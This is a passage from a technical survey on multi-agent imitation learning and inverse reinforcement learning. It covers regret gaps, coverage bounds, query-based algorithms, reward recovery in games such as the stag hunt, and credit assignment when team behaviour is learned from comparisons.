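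For driver 1, the three brackets are $9$, $-4.5$ and $0$. The whole problem is in the first, which compares how the clone and the expert respond to someone who has left the route. More recordings of obedient drivers would not reduce it. The second is what the deviation would have gained under the expert, which the learner cannot change. The third is the loss from imperfect copying when everyone obeys, and ordinary imitation learning makes it small.

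They prove that this can happen even if the learner visits every state and takes every joint action exactly as often as the expert. In the game they use as proof, the regret gap is $H - 2$. The two agents in that game share one reward, so the deviation would benefit both. A large regret gap therefore means the learned behaviour is unstable, but whether this hurts anyone depends on the game. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, it always hurts one of the players.

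With a single agent, the regret gap and the value gap are equal. A single agent can deviate only by switching to another policy, so its regret is the best possible return minus its own return. Subtracting the expert's regret from the agent's cancels the best possible return and leaves the expert's return minus the agent's, which is the value gap.

### Coverage, or an expert who answers questions

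The learner needs to find out what the expert would do after a deviation. Tang and colleagues consider two ways it could do this. The recordings might include every state, for instance because the experts sometimes act at random, or the learner might be able to ask the expert.

Suppose the recordings include every state, and the expert spends at least a share $\beta$ of its time in each one. Suppose also that a single wrong step lowers the total reward by at most $u$ if the expert takes over afterwards, which rules out irreversible mistakes such as car crashes. A joint clone with an average error of $\epsilon_{\text{BC}}$ then has a regret gap of at most the order of $\epsilon_{\text{BC}}\,uH/\beta$. This guarantee is weak in games with many states, because the shares add up to one and $\beta$ therefore can't exceed one divided by the number of states. Practising in the environment, as in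 adversarial imitation, doesn't improve the guarantee, whereas with a single agent it keeps small errors from compounding.

The MALICE algorithm removes $\beta$ from the bound by giving recorded states different weights. If a deviation would put the group in some state half the time, but only one recorded step in a hundred is in that state, each of those steps counts fifty times. MALICE calculates these weights for every possible deviation and trains against the worst case. The bound falls to the order of $\epsilon uH$, where $\epsilon$ is now the weighted error. But rarely visited states still have few examples, so making the weighted error small takes more recordings.

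BLADES gets the same bound without requiring coverage. It extends DAgger to agents that deliberately deviate, by making each agent deviate in turn and asking the expert for recommendations in the states that follow.

Both algorithms loop over every possible deviation, and there are far too many for this to be practical. An agent with four actions in a game with 72 states has $4^{72}$, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$, deterministic policies it could deviate to. Tang and colleagues present the algorithms as idealised and leave practical versions to others.

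### Why recordings alone are not enough

How many recordings would suffice? Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, gave the first answer for Nash equilibria, mostly in two-player zero-sum games. It depends on a quantity with the unlovely name of concentrability coefficient, which measures how much more often a deviation would visit a state than the demonstrations do. In one common version,

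$$C(\pi) = \max_i \;\max_{\pi_i^* \in \text{BR}_i(\pi_{-i})} \;\max_s \; \frac{d^{(\pi_i^*,\, \pi_{-i}^E)}(s)}{d^{\pi^E}(s)}.$$

Here $d(s)$ is how often a joint policy visits state $s$, and $\text{BR}_i(\pi_{-i})$ is the set of best responses to the other agents' policies. The deviating agent picks its best response to the learned policy, and the formula considers which states it would then visit if the others were experts. The coefficient is at least 50 if this play visits some state fifty times as often as the recordings do, and infinite if it visits a state that never appears in them. A similar requirement, unilateral coverage, applies to datasets of human comparisons.

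Freihaut and colleagues proved that if the coefficient is infinite for the expert's own policy, learning from recordings alone can leave a Nash gap as large as the horizon. This holds for every algorithm and any amount of data, even if the learner knows exactly how actions lead to new states. The result is stronger than the earlier one from Tang and colleagues, because in their game a learner with that knowledge could steer back to familiar states.

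A small coefficient for the expert's policy doesn't guarantee that copying is safe, even when it equals 1, where the 2025 paper expected cloning to work well. In the two-driver example, driver 1's best response to the real expert is to stay on the route, which leads only to recorded states, so the coefficient is exactly 1. The dangerous deviation would be a bad choice against the expert and helps driver 1 only against the clone.

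*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) settled the question with a three-state game. From the starting state, player 2 can move to a safe state with zero reward or to a third state, where the two play a version of Matching Pennies. Each shows heads or tails, and one player wins if they match while the other wins if they differ. Player 2 loses on average in the third state if player 1 plays well, so at equilibrium player 2 never goes there. Recordings of equilibrium play therefore never show how player 1 would play in that state.

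Suppose two versions of this game differ only in the payoffs in the third state, so that player 1 should mix heads and tails differently in each. Both versions produce identical recordings. Any algorithm that learns only from recordings must therefore return the same policy for both, and that policy is wrong in at least one of them. In that version, player 2 can move to the third state and exploit the error. A better algorithm can't fix this, because the recordings contain no information about which version produced them.

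The relevant coefficient is therefore $C_{\max}$, the largest value of $C(\pi)$ over all policies the learner might end up with. When $C_{\max}$ is finite, the same game gives a lower bound on the data needed. The third state appears in roughly one recording in $C_{\max}$, and telling apart two versions whose values differ by $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ visits. Reaching a Nash gap of $\varepsilon$ thus requires at least the order of $C_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ recordings, while behavioural cloning needs at most the order of $C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$. Both bounds grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so no method that relies on a fixed dataset scales better with $\varepsilon$ than plain cloning.

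Calculating $C_{\max}$ is hard even for a small grid world, so someone with a dataset usually can't check whether cloning it is safe.

### What it costs to ask

If the learner can question an expert, it no longer needs coverage, but it must still choose which questions to ask. *Learning Equilibria from Data* presents two algorithms that avoid looping over every deviation.

MAIL-BRO assumes access to a best-response oracle, a program that returns the strongest possible opponent for any given policy. In each round, the learner plays against that opponent, queries the expert about what it would do in a state they reach, and shifts probability towards the expert's answer. Because the opponent steers play towards the learner's weak points, the queries are concentrated there. The method needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ queries to reach a Nash gap of $\varepsilon$.

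Such an oracle is a strong assumption when the reward is unknown. MURMAIL replaces it with an opponent trained to reach states where the learner and the expert disagree most. The disagreement in a state is the squared distance between their action probabilities, which the program can estimate from two separate queries to the expert. Training this opponent takes many queries in every round, which raises the total to the order of $\varepsilon^{-8}$.

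MAIL-WARM, from *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, explores the game before imitating the expert. One player follows the expert while the other practises reaching each state at each step of the game. The program records the expert's actions during this phase, swaps the roles and then runs ordinary behavioural cloning on the new recordings. This reduces the number of queries to the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$, and Freihaut and colleagues prove that no method can improve on that exponent.

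| Method | What it needs | Expert data for a Nash gap of $\varepsilon$ | Effect of halving $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Recordings with finite $C_{\max}$ | Order of $C_{\max}^2\,\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 4 times the data |
| MAIL-BRO | Expert to query, best-response oracle | Order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | 16 times |
| MURMAIL | Expert to query | Order of $\varepsilon^{-8}$ | 256 times |
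| MAIL-WARM | Expert to query | Order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 4 times |

The exponents leave out some very large factors. The query bound for MAIL-WARM also grows with the seventh power of the horizon and the cubes of the numbers of states and actions. For a game of 10 steps with 72 states, 4 actions and a target of 0.1, the formula gives about $2 \times 10^{16}$ queries, ignoring constant factors. This is a worst-case bound, and actual runs need far fewer queries.

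Freihaut and colleagues tested the methods on a three-by-three grid where two players race to a goal. The clone's Nash gap stayed about the same with more data. The gaps of MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM shrank as the number of queries grew, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries. Recording a mixture of several equilibria improved coverage and reduced the clone's gap, but did not eliminate it.

The expert in these tests was a program that had solved the game. A human expert would be harder to use, because the theory requires equilibrium play in positions that skilled players avoid and so have little experience with. The learner may also need to query the expert about the same position many times to estimate how the expert randomises.

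### Games where copying is safer

These results concern the worst case, and copying works better in some games. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, studied when a small copying error guarantees a small Nash gap. The learner recovers the expert's equilibrium if the expert visits every state and the learner exactly matches the frequency of every state and joint action, but neither condition is enough alone.

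When recordings show where agents went but not what they did, a policy that matches only the experts' states can perform much worse than the experts. Bergerault and colleagues show this with a three-state cooperative game. The experts spend a third of their time in each state and earn an average of two-thirds of a point per step. Another policy spends exactly the same share of time in each state, but the agents use different actions to move between states and lose a point per step.

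They also show that computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given copying error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even when the whole game is known. No efficient algorithm is known for finding a Nash equilibrium, so an efficient program for computing the gap is unlikely to exist. Even a developer who measures the copying error accurately therefore has no general way to convert it into a precise statement about exploitability.

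Their positive result is for experts with dominant strategies, meaning that each expert's policy is a best response whatever the others do. For $n$ agents and a copying error of $\epsilon_{\text{BC}}$,

$$\text{NashGap}(\pi) \le \frac{2n\,\epsilon_{\text{BC}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With discount factor $\gamma$, a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ is effectively the length of the game. With two agents, an error of 0.001 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the Nash gap is at most 0.4, out of a possible 20. The gap is small because, if the expert's policy is a best response to whatever the other agents do, it is also a best response to the slightly wrong copies, so an agent cannot do better by moving to states the recordings do not show.

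Dominant strategies are rare in the situations that make multi-agent learning interesting. Driver 1's best choice, for example, depends on how driver 2 will respond. For such games, Bergerault and colleagues add a term, $\delta(\epsilon_{\text{BC}})$, that measures how much an agent's best response can change when the others change their behaviour slightly. The bound becomes $(2n\epsilon_{\text{BC}} + \delta(\epsilon_{\text{BC}}))/(1-\gamma)^2$. In some games, $\delta$ jumps to its maximum after an arbitrarily small error, which makes the bound useless. Bergerault and colleagues suggest that rewarding agents for some randomness would smooth out these jumps.

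Another way around the impossibility results is to generalise from familiar states to unfamiliar ones. The proofs use states with nothing in common, whereas a side road in one part of town resembles side roads elsewhere. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies linear Markov games, in which each state and action has a list of $d$ numerical features. When the others play as experts, an agent's rewards and movements between states are linear functions of these features. The recordings then need to cover only the relevant combinations of features, not every state. The coefficient that measures this coverage is never larger than $C_{\max}$ and can be finite when $C_{\max}$ is infinite.

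On the same three-by-three grid, cloning failed when each state had its own features, and again with 80 hand-designed features describing how the players' positions were related. With features from a neural network, the clone's Nash gap fell to zero. Cloning can evidently work with good features, but they are difficult to find. Viano and colleagues therefore also give an algorithm that queries the expert. It needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ queries, a number that depends on $d$ rather than on the number of states.

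They then built a version with deep neural networks and tested it on Connect4, where the first player can always force a win. A perfect solver acted as the expert. The table gives the share of games that each learner won as first player. The first opponent was trained to exploit the learner, and the others were solvers with increasing amounts of noise in their play.

| Opponent | With expert queries | Behavioural cloning |
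|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Solver, noise level 1 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Solver, noise level 2 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Solver, noise level 3 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Solver, noise level 4 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Solver, noise level 5 | 0.97 | 0.54 |

Querying the expert helped a lot, but the learner still won only about one in five games against the opponent trained to exploit it, while the expert would have won them all.

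In a mean-field game, which models a very large population, each agent responds to the distribution of the whole population but is too small to change it, so one driver's detour provokes no response from the rest. However, small copying errors by everyone shift the population, and the shift can compound. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) bounds the Nash gap after cloning by a quantity that grows like $(1 + L_P + L_E)^H$ over $H$ steps, where $L_P$ and $L_E$ measure how strongly the environment and the expert respond to the population. If the two add up to 0.1, this factor is about 117 after 50 steps and 13,800 after 100. For adversarial imitation, the bound grows only with the square of the horizon. Both are upper bounds, so cloning may do better than its bound, but practice in the environment does seem to help with equilibrium as well as value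 in these games.

### When the value gap is enough

If every agent will follow the learned policy, the value gap is the right measure and single-agent methods carry over. A company that runs all the robots in its warehouse, for example, doesn't need to worry that one of them will deviate from the policy for its own gain, and the same is true of the block-pushing robots trained with R2BC. Tang and colleagues show that joint cloning keeps the value gap to the order of $\epsilon_{\text{BC}}H^2$, and that a joint form of inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agents practise in the environment, keeps it to the order of $\epsilon H$, where $\epsilon$ is the matching error per step.

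A person who joins the group is a harder case, even if they don't want to exploit anyone. If they walk round the kitchen the other way, the clones may end up in states that the recordings never showed. The value gap doesn't cover this, because the person isn't following the learned policy. The regret gap doesn't fully cover it either, because it measures how much the person could gain by deviating, while a clumsy or unfamiliar partner may deviate in ways that make everyone worse off. A robot cook can therefore do well on both measures and still be a poor partner for someone it has not met.

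## What can be inferred about goals by watching agents interact?

A robot cook would cope better with an unfamiliar partner if it knew what its demonstrators were trying to achieve. If it had learned that they wanted soup served quickly and disliked collisions, it could work out a sensible response even when its partner's behaviour didn't appear in the demonstrations.

Inverse reinforcement learning aims to infer agents' goals from their recorded behaviour. With several agents, this usually means finding a reward for each agent that makes the observed joint policy $\pi$ an equilibrium. Game theorists call this problem inverse game theory and often study it in single-step games.

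The feasible reward set contains every reward that fits the observed behaviour in this way. As with a single agent, it always includes a reward of zero everywhere, a problem that Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) raise in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*. Researchers therefore add assumptions to shrink the set, and the recovered rewards are only as reliable as those assumptions.

### What researchers assume about the agents

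In their 2010 study of the four traffic signals, Natarajan and colleagues assumed that the signals cooperated under a central controller. If a team shares one reward and acts as well as a single planner could, inferring that reward is much like inferring a single agent's. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the feasible set in this case. Rewards in the set can differ in how heavily they penalise joint actions that the team never takes, and in when the team receives reward, as long as the same behaviour remains best.

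Rivals don't act like a single planner. In 2014, Lin and colleagues proposed a Bayesian method for zero-sum games that treats the observed play as a Nash equilibrium, and in 2018 they extended it to other kinds of equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi describe the set of feasible rewards for general Markov games, where interests may partly conflict.

Assuming that agents play an exact equilibrium rules out mistakes. If a cook once walks into a wall, the only feasible rewards are those under which the delay does not reduce the cook's return. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed instead that agents choose better actions more often, but not always. In their model, agents revise their actions in turn, each responding noisily to the others' current actions, and the predicted behaviour is the long-run distribution of joint actions.

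### The stag hunt

An example that Freihaut and Ramponi use shows how little an exact equilibrium can reveal. Two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. In this version, each gets 3 if both choose Stag, 1 if both choose Hare, and nothing if their choices differ. Both choosing Stag is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Hare.

Suppose an observer sees both hunters choose Stag every time. For this to be an equilibrium, the rewards have to satisfy only two inequalities:

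$$\begin{aligned} R_1(\text{Stag}, \text{Stag}) &\ge R_1(\text{Hare}, \text{Stag}), \\ R_2(\text{Stag}, \text{Stag}) &\ge R_2(\text{Stag}, \text{Hare}). \end{aligned}$$

The game has eight payoffs, two for each pair of choices. Four appear in the inequalities and the other four can be anything, so both of the following games are feasible. Hunter 1's payoff is listed first.

| Recovered game A | Hunter 2: Stag | Hunter 2: Hare |
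|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1: Stag | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Hunter 1: Hare | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

| Recovered game B | Hunter 2: Stag | Hunter 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1: Stag | 2, 2 | −1, 2 |
| Hunter 1: Hare | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

In game A, Stag is better whatever the other hunter does (2 against 0, or 0 against −1), so both choosing Stag is the only equilibrium. In game B, a hunter whose partner chooses Stag gets 2 either way, while a hunter whose partner chooses Hare does better with Stag (−1 against −10). Every outcome in which at least one hunter chooses Stag is therefore an equilibrium. Both choosing Hare is an equilibrium of the real game but not of either recovered game.

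The error matters once the partner changes. If the new partner always hunts hares, the best choice in the real game is Hare, which earns 1. An agent trained on either recovered game would choose Stag and earn nothing.

Freihaut and Ramponi consider accepting only rewards that fit every equilibrium of the original game. This would rule out both tables, but an observer rarely sees every equilibrium, and computing even one is intractable in general.

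### What noisy choices reveal

If the hunters choose noisily, how often they choose Stag shows how much better it is for them. Let $\Delta_i$ be hunter $i$'s expected advantage from choosing Stag instead of Hare, given how often the other hunter chooses each. With a noise parameter $\lambda_i$, the usual model is

$$P_i(\text{Stag}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\Delta_i/\lambda_i)}, \quad\text{so}\quad \Delta_i = \lambda_i \ln\frac{P_i(\text{Stag})}{1-P_i(\text{Stag})}.$$

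With a noise parameter of 1, choosing Stag 88 per cent of the time implies an advantage of $\ln(0.88/0.12)$, or about 2, while choosing it 60 per cent of the time implies an advantage of about 0.4. Researchers call such play entropy-regularised because the same formula describes players who receive a bonus for randomness on top of their payoffs.

In Freihaut and Ramponi's worked example, hunter 1 chooses Stag 78 per cent of the time and hunter 2 does so 89 per cent of the time. The observer knows that the payoffs are symmetric and that the noise parameters are 2 and 1. Let $a$ be the gain from choosing Stag instead of Hare when the other hunter chooses Stag, and $d$ the gain from choosing Hare instead of Stag when the other chooses Hare. Then

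$$\begin{aligned} 0.89a - 0.11d &= 2\ln(0.78/0.22) \approx 2.53, \\ 0.78a - 0.22d &= \ln(0.89/0.11) \approx 2.09. \end{aligned}$$

The solution is $a \approx 3$ and $d \approx 1$, which matches the real game. Both recovered games above have a negative $d$, so the observer can now reject them.

This success depends on how much the observer already knew. If the hunters had been equally noisy and had settled on the same mix of choices, the two equations would have been identical and could not have fixed both unknowns. Doubling all the payoffs and both noise parameters also leaves behaviour unchanged, so an observer who doesn't know how noisy the players are cannot tell the scale of their payoffs. Even in the worked example, the observer learns only the differences between payoffs, since $a = 3$ could come from payoffs of 3 and 0 or of 103 and 100.

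Rewards are harder to infer in larger games. Suppose two players have five actions each. In any state, one player's choice frequencies give four independent equations, but that player has 25 unknown rewards, one for each joint action. Without further assumptions, the observer can recover only the average reward for each action, given how the other player behaves. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) likewise finds that noisy play in competitive games leaves a set of possible rewards, unless the observed policies supply enough independent equations.

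One way to infer unique rewards, up to an added constant, is to assume that the game is zero-sum and that each reward is the sum of two terms, one for each player's action. These assumptions exclude the stag hunt, where the value of choosing Stag depends on what the other hunter does.

Noise doesn't always rule out multiple equilibria either. Freihaut and Ramponi treat entropy regularisation as guaranteeing a single equilibrium, but it does so only with enough noise. If both hunters in the real game have a noise parameter of 0.25, there is one equilibrium in which they almost always choose Stag and another in which they choose it about 3 per cent of the time. An observer could recover the payoffs perfectly and still not know which equilibrium to expect from a new pair.

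### How much data it takes

Freihaut and Ramponi also give the first bounds on how many samples are enough. For equilibria without randomness, the number is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\, S \prod_i |A_i|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $S$ is the number of states, $|A_i|$ the number of actions agent $i$ has, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $\varepsilon$ the Nash gap that the observer will tolerate. The product makes this expensive for large groups. Four agents with five actions each have 625 joint actions, and a fifth such agent raises the number to 3,125. The bound also assumes a simulator in which the learner can try any joint action in any state.

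For noisy play by two agents, the bound also grows with the inverse fourth power of the probability of the rarest action. If the rarest action has a probability of 1 per cent, this multiplies the bound by 100 million. The bound is an upper limit, so a better method or analysis might give a much lower one.

Some of the observations are needed to learn how the environment responds to joint actions. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, studied two-player games with a single step, which have no such response to learn. In these games, the number of observations needed grows with the number of actions each player has, rather than with the product of those two numbers.

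They also found that no amount of data is enough in general if the players are at an exact equilibrium. Suppose a player chooses Hare in all of 1,000 recorded games. If the player never chooses Stag, Hare only has to be at least as good as Stag. If the player chooses Stag once in a million games, the two must be equally good, since otherwise the player would gain by never choosing the worse one. The 1,000 games are consistent with both cases, yet the feasible payoffs are very different. Barbara and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a minimum probability for every action that a player uses, or by looking for payoffs for which the play is approximately an equilibrium.

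### Learning rewards with neural networks

The natural way to fit rewards to noisy play is to choose the rewards that make the recordings most probable. This requires finding the equilibrium for every candidate set of rewards, which is impractical in a large game. Yu and colleagues instead use pseudolikelihood, which multiplies together the probabilities of each agent's recorded action given what the others did at that moment. They prove that this leads to the same rewards if there are enough recordings and the experts follow the assumed equilibrium.

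Their method, MA-AIRL, puts this into practice with a version of adversarial imitation. Each agent has a policy $q_i$ and a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an action came from the expert:

$$D_i = \frac{\exp(f_i)}{\exp(f_i) + q_i(a_i \mid s)}, \qquad f_i = g_i(s,a) + \gamma h_i(s') - h_i(s).$$

The network $g_i$ estimates the reward. The network $h_i$ absorbs rewards that affect only timing, such as points that a cook gains for approaching the pot and loses again on leaving. Training then works as follows:

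1. Each agent starts with a policy cloned from the demonstrations and with untrained networks $g_i$ and $h_i$.
2. The agents play using their current policies. The program draws samples from these games and from the demonstrations.
3. For each agent, the program adjusts $g_i$ and $h_i$ so that the discriminator gets better at telling the two sets of samples apart.
4. Each agent improves its policy by reinforcement learning, with $\log D_i - \log(1-D_i)$ as its reward. This equals $f_i - \log q_i$, so the agent favours actions that $f_i$ rates highly while keeping its choices varied.
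5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the policies settle, then returns the policies and the reward estimates $g_i$.

When the copies become perfect, every discriminator outputs a probability of one half. In the earlier method of Song and colleagues, the discriminator then contains no information about the reward. In MA-AIRL, this output means that $\exp(f_i) = q_i$, so $f_i$ still records how strongly the expert favoured each action.

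Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL with 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each from trained programs. In a task where three agents must cover three landmarks, it scored −47.5, compared with −52.8 for the earlier method and −43.2 for the demonstrators. In a competitive task, the correlation between recovered and true returns rose from an average of 0.45 with the earlier method to 0.69 with MA-AIRL, which still leaves about half the variation in the true returns unexplained.

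*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) presents MAMQL, a newer method that does not train a policy against a discriminator. It trains a critic for each agent to estimate the value of that agent's own action, averaged over what the others are likely to do. Each agent chooses partly at random, favouring actions with higher values, and the program adjusts the values until the agent's choices match the demonstrations. It then looks for a reward function consistent with those values.

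The researchers used three simulated tasks. In Gems, two agents collect gems of their own colour, worth 1 each, and purple gems, worth 6. They can collect purple gems only when both are standing on purple gems at the same time. The other two tasks were a short Overcooked game and a junction with four cars. The best competing method in the table is a single-agent method that the researchers extended to several agents.

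| Task | Expert | MAMQL | Best rival | MA-AIRL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gems (score per agent) | 14.42 | 13.05 | 11.45 | 2.04 | 4.45 |
| Overcooked | 24.3 | 13.23 | 8.48 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Junction | 1.72 | 1.71 | 0.31 | −1.62 | −0.14 |

MAMQL nearly matched the expert in Gems and at the junction, but got just over half the expert's score in Overcooked. In Gems, its agents picked up their own gems on the way to purple ones, while the best competing method's agents went only for purple. MAMQL learned in 4,000 to 13,000 games, while the best competing method took 31,000 to 45,000.

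The comparison with cloning doesn't show how much the recovered rewards contributed, because only the MAMQL agents practise in the environment. The poor results for MA-AIRL, which had done well in its own tests, suggest that these methods are sensitive to the task and settings. The experts were again programs, not people, and Haynam and colleagues note that people may have biases that a simple model of noisy choice cannot capture.

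### From pairs of people to a person and a robot

*Dec-AIRL* (Sengadu Suresh, Gui and Doshi, 2023) learned from real people sorting onions and throwing away the blemished ones. Four pairs took part, with partners standing on opposite sides of a table. Cameras recorded each pair sorting ten batches of ten onions, which gave about 25,000 joint states and actions. A robot arm was then to take the place of one person in each pair.

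The main difficulty was that the robot could not see everything its partner saw. During training, the program had access to the person's judgement of whether an onion was blemished, but at the table the robot had to infer it. If the robot wrongly predicted that the person would throw an onion away, both might put an onion back on the table at once and collide. Dec-AIRL therefore learns one shared reward for the pair, but trains each agent's policy to use only what that agent can sense.

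The Dec-AIRL policy led to 27 conflicts of this kind over 2,304 states of the sorting task, compared with 96 for MA-AIRL and 153 for Co-GAIL, an imitation method. In a simulation of a robot feeding a patient, unwanted contacts averaged 7 per meal with Dec-AIRL, 12 with MA-AIRL and 19 with Co-GAIL.

In a small trial with the physical robot, members of the laboratory sorted five batches with it, following a fixed routine. On average, the team removed three out of four blemished onions with Dec-AIRL and three out of five with MA-AIRL, while pairs of people removed them all. The robot used the policy learned in training, so the trial doesn't show whether the recovered reward is useful by itself. Much of the improvement probably came from restricting the policy to what the robot could sense.

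### People who are not at equilibrium

Real people make mistakes, and many are still learning. One response is to look for rewards under which their behaviour is as close as possible to an equilibrium. If $\theta$ stands for the unknown parameters of the rewards, such as the value of a minute's delay, this means solving

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\pi_i'} \big[ V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}; \theta) - V_i(\pi; \theta) \big].$$

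The sum is the Nash gap of the observed behaviour, but here the behaviour is fixed and the rewards vary. Goktas and colleagues treat the problem as a contest in which one side picks reward parameters that make the behaviour look rational and the other picks the deviations that would gain the most. They show that an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time for a wide range of games, including all Markov games with finitely many states and actions. They say the methods of Natarajan, Lin and Yu have no such guarantee.

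Their approach also works when the observer sees only a summary of the behaviour, such as market prices, though with a weaker guarantee. On data from Spanish electricity markets, it predicted prices better than ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method. This is useful evidence, but a model can predict prices well without inferring each company's payoffs correctly.

In *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) tested the same measure on noisy observations. They simulated 20 companies deciding how much to sell in seven markets, then added random errors to the recorded quantities. An older method looks for parameters under which no company could raise its profit by a small change from the recorded quantity. Its predictions became much worse once the errors exceeded about 5 per cent of the true quantities, and with large errors,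 more data made them worse still. Minimising the gains from deviating gave accurate predictions over a much wider range of noise, and more data improved them. The errors in this test were random, whereas human mistakes are often systematic, which can make them look like preferences.

In single-agent settings, one can also infer goals by comparing people who make different mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) lets each demonstrator fall short of optimal behaviour by a limited amount and keeps only the rewards that fit everyone's demonstrations.

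The right assumption about behaviour can also depend on the situation. In *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026) simulated pairs of drivers who reach a junction and either wait or go. In one test, each driver received private advice on what to do and followed it. A model that assumed a correlated equilibrium, in which nobody gains by ignoring such advice, correctly predicted 86.4 per cent of actions. An older method based on the same kind of equilibrium predicted 41.8 per cent.

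Without the signal, both models fitted the data poorly. The researchers then used a model in which each driver responds noisily to the other's last action, and it predicted 72.6 per cent of actions. Before choosing a model, someone studying a real junction would therefore need to know whether the drivers are following a common signal.

### Paying agents to reveal what they want

An observer who can change the game can learn more than one who only watches. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an organiser pays players according to their actions and sees how they respond. The players needn't be at equilibrium, as long as they learn well enough to have no regret in the long run, meaning that on average they do about as well as they would have by always playing the best single action.

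Suppose a cook values making soup at 0.8 and salad at 0.3, and an organiser wants to infer the difference by paying the cook for each dish. The organiser keeps adjusting the payments to minimise the cook's total of value and payment, for a given average payment. Because the cook keeps looking for the better option, the organiser does best by making both equally attractive. Over time, the average payment for salad settles at 0.5 more than the payment for soup, which is the difference in value. Raising the payment for salad until the cook switches would be less reliable, because a learner also responds to past payments and may switch late.

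With several players, the organiser also sends private signals so it can study one player at a time. The number of rounds needed grows as a power of the number of joint actions, and halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. The total payment grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so studying a large group would be expensive.

Payments still can't reveal preferences that never affect a player's choices. A cook may hate her partner's loud music, but if she minds it equally whatever she does, no payment for her own actions will show how much she minds it. Zhang and colleagues note that equilibria can be predicted without these preferences. However, anyone using the recovered values to decide what would be good for both cooks would need them.

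### When a reward is worth more than a copy

If the agents will do the same task in the same place with the same partners, copying the demonstrated behaviour is simpler than inferring rewards and avoids their ambiguity. An inferred reward becomes useful when conditions change. For example, city planners who know how much drivers value their time can estimate how they would respond to a new toll.

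Inferring a reward doesn't automatically solve the problem of unrecorded deviations. In the example of the two drivers, the observer can infer little from the recordings about the rewards on the side road without further assumptions. One option is to assume that rewards depend on a few features, such as travel time and collisions. The observer may then be able to estimate the weight of each feature from ordinary driving and apply the same weights to the side road. But the inferred rewards will be wrong if the assumed features leave out one that matters to the drivers.

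A nearly correct reward does not guarantee good behaviour either. Barbara and colleagues warn that an equilibrium computed from slightly wrong payoffs can perform arbitrarily badly in the real game, unless something restricts the possible equilibria. Even a perfect reward leaves out conventions. In Coordination Ring, it would favour serving soup and avoiding collisions, but would not indicate whether a robot's partners walk clockwise. A copied policy contains that information, so a robot joining an established group may need both the reward and the policy.

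The main practical argument for recovering rewards is that they carry over to new situations, but this remains largely untested for groups. The MA-AIRL, MAMQL and Dec-AIRL studies all evaluated their agents on the task that the demonstrations came from. A better test would train new agents on the recovered rewards in a kitchen that the demonstrators had never seen, and compare them with agents cloned from the demonstrations.

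## How are rewards learned from comparisons of group behaviour?

A judge can compare games that no skilled team would demonstrate, including ones in which a cook abandons the plan halfway through. Comparisons can therefore provide information about deviations, which recordings of experts leave out. However, the learner still has to work out which agent's behaviour made one game better than the other, and it can only learn about situations in the dataset.

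### One label for the team, or one for each agent

Suppose a judge compares two games, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, played by the same two cooks, and the team's reward is the sum of a reward for each cook. Let $\Delta_i$ be how much more cook $i$ contributed in the first game than in the second. The Bradley-Terry model then gives

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(\Delta_1+\Delta_2)\big)}.$$

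If the judge prefers the first game 88 per cent of the time, the two contributions add up to about 2, but the answers don't show how to split that total. The table gives three splits that fit the answers equally well, along with the answers to expect under each if the judge assessed each cook separately.

| Contributions (cook 1, cook 2) | Team label favours $\tau_1$ | Label for cook 1 favours $\tau_1$ | Label for cook 2 favours $\tau_1$ |
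|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| (5, −3) | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

In the last case, cook 2 did worse in the game labelled as the better team performance. A learner that gives both cooks equal credit would train cook 2 to repeat the mistake.

More team labels can help separate the cooks' contributions if their behaviour varies independently. For example, if only cook 2 acts differently between two games, any difference in quality comes from cook 2. Even then, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit. In Forced Coordination, every soup needs both cooks, so removing either one loses the full 20 points a soup is worth. Measured this way, the two cooks' contributions to each soup add up to 40 points.

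The same difficulty arises over time, because the formula uses only the total reward in each recording and doesn't show which steps earned it. Using short clips or comparing moments within one episode narrows down which steps those were.

### From comparisons to a policy

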